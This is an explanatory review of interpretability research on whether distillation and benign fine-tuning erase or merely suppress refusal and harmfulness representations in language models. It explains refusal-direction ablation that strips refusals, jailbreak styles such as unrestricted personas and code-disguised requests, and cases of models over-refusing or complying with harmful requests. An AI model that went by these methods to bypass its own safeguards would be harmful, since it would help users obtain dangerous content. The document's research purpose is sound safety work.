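# Does capability distillation remove a model's internal refusal representations or only suppress them?

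## What distillation does to refusal, and what "removed" and "suppressed" mean

Capability distillation trains one language model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher, to pass on a skill such as mathematical reasoning. It is a cheap way to make a capable small model, because the student copies worked solutions that the teacher needed long and expensive training to produce. After distillation, many students answer harmful requests that ordinary chat models of the same family refuse, even though the training material is mostly mathematics, code and everyday questions. It is an open question whether these students can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or can tell them apart as well as before and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, point out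 that a refusal rate doesn't distinguish these two cases, although they call for different repairs.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired tokens more probable.

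The simplest kind of distillation uses only the teacher's text. Developers send the teacher a set of prompts, store its answers and train the student to reproduce them token by token. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's token, so the loss falls towards zero as p approaches 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, call this response-based distillation. They chose it because their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, does not expose its probabilities. Anyone distilling a closed model with the same restriction faces the same limit.

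With an open teacher, the student can learn from the probabilities themselves. If the teacher gives 60% to one word and 30% to another, both numbers enter the training signal, whereas the text preserves only the word that came out. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − α) · CE + α · KL

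CE is the −log p loss from above, computed on reference answers from a dataset. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) over answers y that the teacher would give to a prompt x. Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and KL is zero when they agree. Budathoki and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights CE and KL equally.

Neither loss has a term for refusal. Training makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's on the training prompts and affects its behaviour on other prompts only indirectly. Refusal can therefore weaken even when the teacher's answers are mostly refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three chat models on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. On a separate set of such prompts, the share of unsafe answers from Google's small Gemma-2-2B-IT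 rose from 5.0% to 21.6%. The rise for a Llama model was 1.4 points and not statistically significant. About a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions bordering on the forbidden subject, and dropping those from the data reduced or reversed the damage.

### Where refusal comes from and where it happens

Pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, teaches it to predict ordinary text and does not deliberately teach it to refuse. Developers teach refusal later by fine-tuning the model on example requests paired with the answers they want, then applying reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model is the teacher in much of the research on this question, did this for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts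 with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It scored R1's reasoning as well as the final answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

When someone types a request, software wraps it in a chat template, which is a set of fixed formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the model's turn begins. Two positions in this sequence matter for refusal. The request end is the last token of the user's text, where the model first has the whole request as input. The template end is the last formatting token, where the model computes the first token of its output. A chat model that answers directly must have computed whether to refuse by this point, because its first output token begins either a refusal or an answer.

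Reasoning models write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, before they answer. The decision to refuse could come before the chain of thought, at any point during it, or in the transition to the answer (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). A student that learns to reason from a teacher's traces therefore gains new points where a refusal can fail.

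### How much refusal weakens

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Another language model normally judges the answers, and the rate depends heavily on the threshold it uses for harm. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark and had a judge score each final answer from 1 to 5. Any score above 1 counted as a success. A score of 2 covers answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one non-trivial detail, so the rate counts small lapses the same as full instructions. By this measure the comparison models stayed below 5%, and the reasoning models ranged from 60% to 95%. Some of the nine learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so the range is not purely an effect of distillation.

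*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled models with instruction-tuned ones on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts. The safety score, which is one minus the attack success rate, fell from 80% for the instruction-tuned models to 20% for the distilled ones.

The loss is smaller but still clear in the more controlled experiment of Budathoki and colleagues, who distilled larger chat models into smaller ones on ordinary instruction data without long reasoning. Distillation in the chat template raised attack success from 12.18% to 39.75% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the HarmBench benchmark, and from 16.04% to 51.36% for Gemma-2-2B-IT on SORRY-Bench. Training on plain text did less harm. The choice of benchmark matters as much, since the same Llama student rose only from 2.98% to 4.99% on AdvBench, a third set of harmful requests.

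*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found little loss of refusal in DeepSeek's six distilled models. It compared each one with an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family on a Chinese benchmark. Refusal rates differed by less than five points in either direction, and the rate of harmful answers fell in four of the six pairs. But accuracy at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions also fell in four pairs. The team suggests that the 8-billion-parameter Llama student benefited from the Chinese material in its training data, so the benchmark may partly measure command of Chinese.

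### What the student started from

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of distillation only if the "before" model is the checkpoint that distillation started from, and for the most studied student models it often isn't.

DeepSeek released its six R1-Distill models in January 2025. They are far behind current models, but their weights are public, so anyone can examine their internal activity. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek trained them with two to three passes of supervised fine-tuning over 804,745 samples. These include 395,285 samples of mathematics, 211,129 of code, and 177,812 of general tasks such as writing and factual questions; the small remainder is science and logic. There is no safety category, though the general samples include some fine-tuning data from an earlier model,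 DeepSeek-V3, and that data may contain a few refusals. DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the distilled models, and Yamaguchi and colleagues note that it documents no safety training for them.

According to DeepSeek's model card, only the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, began as an instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B began as Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both are base models, without the later training stages that their separate "Instruct" versions went through. Distillation may therefore have had little trained refusal to remove from these two students.

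A base model may learn some refusal from AI-written answers in its pretraining data. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages it used to pretrain its base model, and other base models may have trained on similar pages. Students may also learn refusal from the teacher. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same opening sentences of reasoning push both of these students towards refusal or towards compliance, and they suggest that both inherited the pattern from R1. If so, distillation gave these students some of their refusal.

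s1.1-7B is a cleaner case because its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Its developers fine-tuned that model on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems with written-out reasoning, so s1.1-7B lost any missing refusal during this training. However, s1.1-7B had both a safer starting model and about 800 times less training data than the R1-Distill models, so a difference between them cannot be attributed to the starting model alone.

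Sources often disagree about which models DeepSeek's distilled models started from. NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lists the base model as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which contradicts DeepSeek's documentation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe the Instruct versions as the base models of all six distilled models. Yong and Bach list the starting points of the two smaller R1-Distill models only as "Llama-3.1" and "Qwen", and a footnote gives Qwen2.5-Instruct as the starting point of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas DeepSeek names Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yong and Bach's comparison models refuse so consistently that they are probably the Instruct versions.

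| Source | Student | "Before" model | Before → after | Is it the true starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Attack success under 5% → 60–95% (range over all nine models) | Yes |
| Yong and Bach | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | "Llama-3.1", "Qwen" | Same range | Unclear, probably not |
| Kini and colleagues | Distilled reasoning models | "Matched instruction-tuned baselines" | Attack success 20% → 80% | Only where distillation began from the Instruct model |
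| Budathoki and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after distillation | The same model before it | Attack success 12.18% → 39.75% | Yes |
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers 3.67% → 3.02% | No |
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Harmful answers 6.91% → 3.46% | Yes |

Comparing a reasoning model with its Instruct sibling shows what a user gives up by choosing it over the ordinary chat model, but not whether distillation took anything away. Among the R1-Distill pairs in the table, only the 70B one has the right baseline, and it shows no loss of refusal. The refusal rate rose slightly, from 52.48% to 55.08%, while harmful answers halved. This result comes from one benchmark in one language, so it supports only a tentative conclusion. The firm evidence that distillation weakens refusal comes from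 s1.1-7B and the student models of Budathoki and colleagues.

### Three hypotheses about the change

"Removed" and "suppressed" can each apply to two representations inside a model. The harmfulness representation is the internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the refusal representation is the activity that predicts or causes a refusal. Researchers look for both with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. They also change that activity by adding a direction to it (steering) or deleting one from it (ablation), and they retrain students on a little safety data to see how fast refusal returns. Distinguishing the two representations gives three hypotheses, and these tests should give different results under each.

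Under *lost recognition*, the student no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A frozen probe, which researchers fit on the starting model and apply unchanged to the student, should fail at the end of the request. It should fail worst in the students that comply most, a pattern that Cao and colleagues derive from the idea that fine-tuning makes a model forget. A refit probe, trained afresh on the student, should fail too. If it succeeds where the frozen one fails, the information is still there in a different form. Steering towards refusal might make the student refuse, but indiscriminately, because it could not tell which requests are harmful. Retraining would have to teach the distinction again, which should take many varied examples, and the result should carry over poorly to kinds of harm that the examples leave out.

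A student might also recognise harm but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal. This *lost signal* hypothesis predicts that a harmfulness probe works as well at the end of the request as it did before distillation. By the end of the template, however, harmful requests should resemble harmless ones, and no refusal signal should appear later in the chain of thought. Ablating the refusal direction should change little because little of the signal is left. Adding the direction back should restore refusals, provided that the later layers can still use the signal to produce a refusal. Retraining should restore refusals quickly and broadly, since the student already recognises harm and needs only a new link from that recognition to refusing.

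The *override* hypothesis fits the word "suppressed". The student forms both representations, but something in its subsequent reasoning overrides them, such as a sentence assuming that the user has a good motive. Probes should detect both signals near their original strength when the chain of thought begins. Further along, the signals should fade or stop affecting the answer. The timing of an intervention therefore matters. Preventing the student from reasoning should bring refusals back, and so should steering just after the sentence that excuses the request. Ablating the refusal direction at the outset should raise compliance further, because the signal still stops some answers. A few training examples whose reasoning ends in a refusal should be enough to restore refusals.

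Override during reasoning cannot explain every lost refusal. The student models in Budathoki and colleagues' study answer without a chain of thought and still lost refusals. Yong and Bach, who favour a version of override for reasoning models, write that it explains only a portion of the failures they observed. Different hypotheses may hold for different requests to the same model.

The tests also differ in strength, and retraining is the weakest. Fast recovery is consistent with both lost signal and override. It doesn't rule out lost recognition either, because a model that learned in pretraining what poison does could relearn from a handful of examples which requests to treat as harmful. Successful steering towards refusal is similarly ambiguous. Probes at the end of the request and the end of the template separate the hypotheses better, but a successful probe shows only that the information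 is present. Cao and colleagues state that their readout measures what information a model's states carry, not whether the model uses it. A student could carry a clear harm signal that none of its later layers use.

All three hypotheses assume that the starting model had a refusal signal. That is doubtful for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started as Llama-3.1-8B. If its signal at the end of the template is weak, distillation may have weakened it, or the signal may already have been weak in Llama-3.1-8B. Only the same measurement on Llama-3.1-8B can distinguish these explanations. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the baseline would count a signal the student never had as one that distillation removed.

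## How researchers look for harmfulness and refusal inside a model

Testing the three hypotheses requires precise measures of a model's internal activity and of what happens when researchers change it.

### The residual stream

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is 4,096 long in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position i as two additions:

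x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Because of this structure, it matters where in the prompt researchers measure. The formatting tokens are fixed, so the vector at the end of the template can differ between a harmful and a harmless request only if attention has brought in information from the request. A model can therefore have a clear harm signal at the end of the request and a weak one at the end of the template.

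In the formulas below, h is an activation, the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Most of the tools assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that moving h along that direction strengthens the concept. Arditi and colleagues describe this as a widespread hypothesis. Tools that rely on it can miss anything a model encodes in a more complicated way.

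### Probes, separation and retention

A linear probe computes the probability that a request is harmful from a single activation:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The function σ maps the score w · h + b to a probability between 0 and 1, and a positive score means "harmful". To fit a probe, researchers run the model on several hundred labelled requests, save the activations, and choose w and b so that the correct labels get high probability. Fitting the probe does not change the model. For each layer, Cao and colleagues fitted one probe at the request end and another at the template end, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests for fitting and 288 of each for testing.

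A common summary of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Many harm probes are already near 1 on the original model, which leaves the AUROC little room to show change. Cao and colleagues therefore also report the separation d′:

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / s

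Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is the square root of the average of their two variances. If the scores follow bell curves, halving the distance between the groups, from a d′ of 10 to 5, barely changes the AUROC, which stays above 0.999.

Retention compares two models:

retention = d′ in the trained model / d′ in the original model

A retention of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as before, and 0 means it no longer separates them. A frozen probe keeps the same w and b in both models, whereas a refit probe gets new values for the trained model.

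### Directions, cosine similarity and projection gap

Researchers can also compute a direction from averages alone, without fitting a classifier. The difference-in-means direction is

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), with r̂ = r / ‖r‖

where μ is the mean activation over a set of requests and ‖r‖ is the length of r, so that r̂ has length 1. Applied to the same requests, this formula gives the harmfulness direction at the request end and the refusal direction at the template end.

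Cosine similarity measures how far a direction has turned:

cos(r₁, r₂) = r̂₁ · r̂₂

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A student can be compared with its starting model this way because it was trained from that model's weights, so their activations use the same coordinates. The comparison would be meaningless between unrelated models. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than chance would produce.

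The projection gap measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along a direction:

gap = mean of h · r̂ over harmful requests − mean of h · r̂ over harmless requests

Budathoki and colleagues compute the gap with each model's own direction. On the requests that define the direction, the gap is ‖r‖, the distance between the two means, so a pure rotation does not affect it. The gap also does not account for how widely the activations scatter, and its scale differs between models. Before distillation it was 368.78 in Gemma-2-2B-IT and 20.38 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but this does not mean that Gemma separated the requests eighteen times better.

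### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. In the original model, the mean activation is (3, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Distillation produces two student models with the same harmless mean and spread as the original. The harmful mean is (1.5, 2.6) in student A and (1.5, 0) in student B.

The best linear probe on the original model uses only the first coordinate, because that is where the groups differ. Its separation is 3 / 1 = 3. In both students, the harmful mean on that coordinate is 1.5, so the frozen probe's separation is 1.5 and its retention is 0.5.

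Refitting a probe allows its direction to change. In student A, the distance between the means is √(1.5² + 2.6²) ≈ 3.0, so a probe pointing from one mean to the other has a separation of 3.0 and a retention of 1.0. In student B, the distance between the means is only 1.5, so the refit probe does no better than the frozen one.

| Measure | Original | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | (3, 0) | (1.5, 2.6) | (1.5, 0) |
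| Retention, frozen probe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retention, refit probe | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine with the original direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Projection gap, own direction | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Only student B has lost information. In student A, the same information lies along a direction 60 degrees from the old one. B would look unchanged if we measured only cosine similarity, and A would look unchanged if we measured only the projection gap. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean that information was lost. If B's spread had also halved, to 0.5, its separation would be 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 and it would have lost nothing, although the gap would still be 1.5.

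A frozen probe's threshold can fail badly even when the information is still present. With the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the original means, the probe misses about 7% of harmful requests in the original model and half of them in each student.

Student A might also behave like student B. If A's later layers respond only to the first coordinate, as the original model's did, they receive half the old signal, and A may refuse less often even though all the information is present. If training adapted those layers to the new direction, A's refusal rate may not fall. Neither probe can distinguish these cases.

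### One direction for refusal

To test what later layers do with a signal, researchers change it by steering, where α sets the strength, or by ablation:

steering: h′ = h + α r

ablation: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

After ablation, the projection of h′ onto r̂ is zero. In the worked example, ablating the original direction (1, 0) from student B erases the whole difference between harmful and harmless requests. The same ablation in student A moves the harmful mean from (1.5, 2.6) to (0, 2.6) and leaves most of the difference. An ablation test on a distilled model should therefore use the student's own direction as well as the original model's.

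In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied both interventions to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction at every layer for every template token after the request. They kept the candidate that best removed refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the chosen direction at all layers and positions made refusals much rarer and unsafe answers common. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and described yoga as potentially dangerous.

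The team concluded that a single direction mediates refusal, and measuring that direction became standard in later work. However, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a replication in which ablating the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so some refusals did not depend on it. Refusal may also involve several directions. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two in Gemma-2-9B-IT, with a cosine similarity of 0.25.

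Arditi and colleagues also warned that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method cannot distinguish these possibilities because it compares harmful requests with harmless ones, and a well-trained chat model refuses nearly all of the former and almost none of the latter. In a distilled student that answers most harmful requests, the same method still produces a direction, but that direction may have little to do with refusing.

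### Harmfulness at the request end, refusal at the template end

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They had noticed that chat models refuse far less often when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

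The researchers first located two reference clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell nearer to, where a mistake was answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. At the end of the request, answered harmful requests lay nearer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests lay nearer to the harmless one. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and each mistake lay nearer to the cluster of requests that got the same response. So activations at the end of the request reflect whether the request is harmful, and activations at the end of the template reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

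The harmfulness and refusal directions also differ, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But steering along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate alone cannot show that they play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the model normally replies "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

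The "Certainly" result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct reply for a harmless request and a word that a push towards refusal should make more likely. Zhao and colleagues also steered the model along the refusal direction on harmful requests, and the normal reply of "Certainly" turned into "No". If that reply reflected a judgement, the model would now consider the request harmless, which is implausible. The direction probably just makes negative words more likely. Replying to a reader's related objection under their LessWrong post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team said that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. They also reported that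 harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk while refusal directions are more consistent, so an average harmfulness direction may fit some kinds of harm poorly.

Cao and colleagues found a similar division with probes in chat models that they had not yet fine-tuned. They tested the probes on harmful requests from new sources and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful and chat models tend to refuse. The template-end probe flagged 97–99% of the harmful requests but also 47–83% of the harmless ones, much as an overcautious model would refuse them. The request-end probe was closer to the content of the request and flagged only 1–6% of the harmless ones. However, it caught only 27–51% of the harmful requests at its original threshold, so it was not a reliable detector.

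Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed how the models represented harmfulness internally. The result fits a loss of the refusal signal better than a loss of the ability to recognize harm. However, this fine-tuning deliberately targeted refusal, and capability distillation does not.

### Where the two directions diverge

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between the two directions peaks around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28. Harmfulness and refusal are therefore closely linked midway through the model, but in the late layers one signal can be strong while the other is weak.

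In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, the cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at layer 28. Chua and colleagues compared five model families and found the clearest separation at the prompt in Llama and Gemma, and more overlap in Mistral and Qwen. The overlap in Qwen seems inconsistent with the low cosines they report for the same model. At the least, a layer that separates the two signals well in a Llama student may be the wrong one to examine in a Qwen student, and a comparison of a student before and after distillation should use the same layer each time.

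Chua and colleagues showed that the separation between harmfulness and refusal matters for behaviour by studying successful jailbreaks on the Llama model. Prompts that assign the model an unrestricted persona activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Prompts that reword a request to sound innocent did the reverse, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. A model can therefore fail to refuse whether its harmfulness direction is active or suppressed, even when its weights are unchanged.

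The harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart in other models too. In OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a d′ of 5.01 for the harmfulness direction and a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) instead compares the harmfulness direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between them is at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. The length of that change grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, so refusal becomes prominent late.

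Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced the two signals to different parts of the layers. They convert an activation into the scores z that the model would give to each word in its vocabulary if it stopped at that point. Then they compare words typical of refusing with words typical of complying:

E(h) = log Σ e^z (refusal words) − log Σ e^z (compliance words)

When attention or an MLP adds its output, the resulting change in E is that component's contribution to refusal. The part that responds to harm is the component's average contribution on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones.

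Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Probes could already detect harm from attention outputs in the early layers of the base models, and instruction tuning did not systematically improve detection. The MLPs' contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs. It also shifted toward later layers, with the median share of their positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the layers rising from 23% to 64%. The prompts were not identical, because only the instruction-tuned models received a chat template. But the MLPs' contribution also grew in all six pairs the team retested with the same input at the same position.

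If an R1-Distill student began as a base model, a harm probe that works on it would not show that distillation preserved any safety training, because the base model could probably tell harmful requests from harmless ones without such training.

### What probes cannot show

Activations contain much information that has no obvious role in the decision to refuse. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the template end to detect whether a request was longer than the median of its class, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.94. This result does not show that models refuse requests because of their length.

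A model's internal information about harm does not always determine whether it refuses. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that can skip layers to save computation. A probe at layer 16 detected harmful intent with an AUROC of 0.946, but changing whether a single later layer ran turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer for six combinations of prompt and layer. Such reversals were rare, as another 170 refusals did not change.

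A probe may also have learned differences in topic or style rather than harm, because harmful and harmless requests usually come from different datasets. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe on Gemma-3-4B-it that was 99.6% accurate on requests from the dataset that supplied its harmful examples, but recognised only 29.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 34.2% of those in AdvBench. With a different training set, the figures were 98.8%, 7.5% and 11.9%. The probes of Cao and colleagues generalised better, though their AUROC fell from near 1 to 0.83–0.96 when both the harmful and the ordinary requests came from new sources. The drop means that part of the original separation came from the datasets. Request length did not explain the probes' performance, since they separated pairs with identical word counts almost perfectly.

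If a probe relies partly on writing style, dividing the student's separation by the original model's does not correct for this. A student that still distinguishes the styles but has become worse at recognising harm could have a retention near 1. Requests from new sources, and pairs of requests that differ in harm but little else, give a stricter test. Probes also detect only what researchers have labelled. Crosscoders, which compare two models feature by feature, do not have this limitation.

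### What steering and ablation cannot show

Interventions can reveal causes, but they can also damage the model. Budathoki and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in their distilled Llama student and tested it on 40 harmful requests. Attack success fell from 35% to 20%, but this doesn't show that the student became safer, because the judge counted incoherent answers as harmless. Nine of the 40 answers were repetitive or drifted off topic, compared with one before the ablation. Coherence is difficult to check, and Arditi and colleagues used several measures of it because they considered each one flawed.

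An ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous for another reason. The student may have no refusal signal left, or the signal may lie along a direction that the ablation missed, as in student A of the worked example. If the ablation clearly raises compliance and the answers remain coherent, the student was still using the ablated direction to refuse some requests.

Steering can make a model do things it would never do otherwise. Gemma's refusal to discuss yoga shows that the added vector can cause refusals, but not how Gemma normally judges yoga. Likewise, if adding the original refusal direction makes a distilled student refuse, this shows that the student's later layers can still turn that signal into a refusal. Finding out whether the student ever forms the signal itself requires a measurement on the student without steering.

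The same problem can affect a measurement indirectly. Chua and colleagues wanted to compute directions from activations during harmful answers, but their models refused to write such answers, so they ablated the refusal direction to obtain the text. Their directions therefore come partly from text that the unmodified models would not have written, and a student that complies without ablation may have different activations while it answers.

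A single failed steering attempt also does not show that a model has stopped using its harm signal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was absent from the output. Zhao and colleagues produced refusals by steering along a harmfulness direction in other models. The results may differ because of the model, the layer or the strength of the intervention.

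## Fixed probes applied to 138 models after harmless fine-tuning

Much of the evidence from frozen probes comes from harmless fine-tuning, which resembles distillation in that both train a model to reproduce answers that have little to do with safety, and both can weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues fitted harm probes on eight chat models, trained 138 new versions of those models on harmless data, and applied the probes unchanged to every version. Each version has a known starting model, so the comparison avoids the baseline problem that affects the R1-Distill models.

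### Which training weakened refusal

The eight chat models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct and four Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One of the Qwen3 models is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. All eight answered without a chain of thought.

Three of the five training datasets consist of instructions with answers. Alpaca and Dolly cover general requests, and Code-Alpaca covers programming. The other two contain school math problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The LoRA runs used 1,600 examples each, with three random seeds per setup, and produced 120 models. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, produced the other 18 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B,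 using the three instruction datasets.

The team used 720 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and 720 harmless ones held out from Dolly and Alpaca. Two language models from different families judged the answers to the harmful requests, and they agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA models' answers.

Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if attack success rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven ordinary models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo-2-13B, and MedQA in no model. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did, with attack success between 41% and 84%. The random seed also mattered a good deal. The three Alpaca runs on Llama differed only in their seed, and their attack success was 34%, 47% and 59%.

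### Recognition of harm at the request end

The frozen probe still worked at the end of the request in all 138 trained models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. It should have failed there if the models had stopped recognizing harmful requests. Retention, the trained model's separation divided by the original's, ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. A version of Ministral-8B trained on Code-Alpaca had a retention of 1.03 even though it complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Across all the models, retention at the end of the request had almost no relation to the rise in attack success.

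The probe succeeded even though training had changed the activations at the request end. In the models with weakened refusal, a typical activation there moved by 0.54 times the distance between the original harmful and harmless means, and in one group of models by up to 1.5 times. The movement must have been mostly in directions that the probe ignores, or have shifted the harmful and harmless activations together.

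### The signal at the template end

The same kind of probe gave a different result at the template end, where median retention was 0.38 in the models with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the models that kept it. The scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which stayed where they were. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the group means shrank to a median of 0.53 of its original size, while the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38.

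After fine-tuning, the probe at its original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template end, compared with at most 3% at the request end. The harm signal at the template end had weakened but was still present, since the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly there, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

The signal was smaller in models whose refusal had weakened more. The rank correlation between the rise in attack success and retention at the template end was −0.87 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). Among versions of a single model, it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. However, retention levels cannot be compared across different models. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal retained 0.57–0.76, while some versions of Gemma whose attack success had risen by 8 points or less retained only 0.42–0.50.

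Cao and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful requests average 1. In one example of the pattern, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at the end of the template in the original Llama model, which refused it. After training on Alpaca, the request scored 0.52 and the model complied. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

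In the same Alpaca-trained model, the score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell further, from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score at the end of the request rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. However, there is no fixed score below which the model complies. The score for a third request fell from 0.97 to 0.30, lower than the score for the bank robbery request, and the model still declined it with a warning.

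At the end of the template, the original model's scores poorly predicted which harmful requests its fine-tuned versions would answer, with median AUROCs of 0.45–0.68. The fine-tuned versions' own scores predicted this better, at 0.70–0.96. The harmful requests they answered were not mainly ones that had scored as borderline in the original models.

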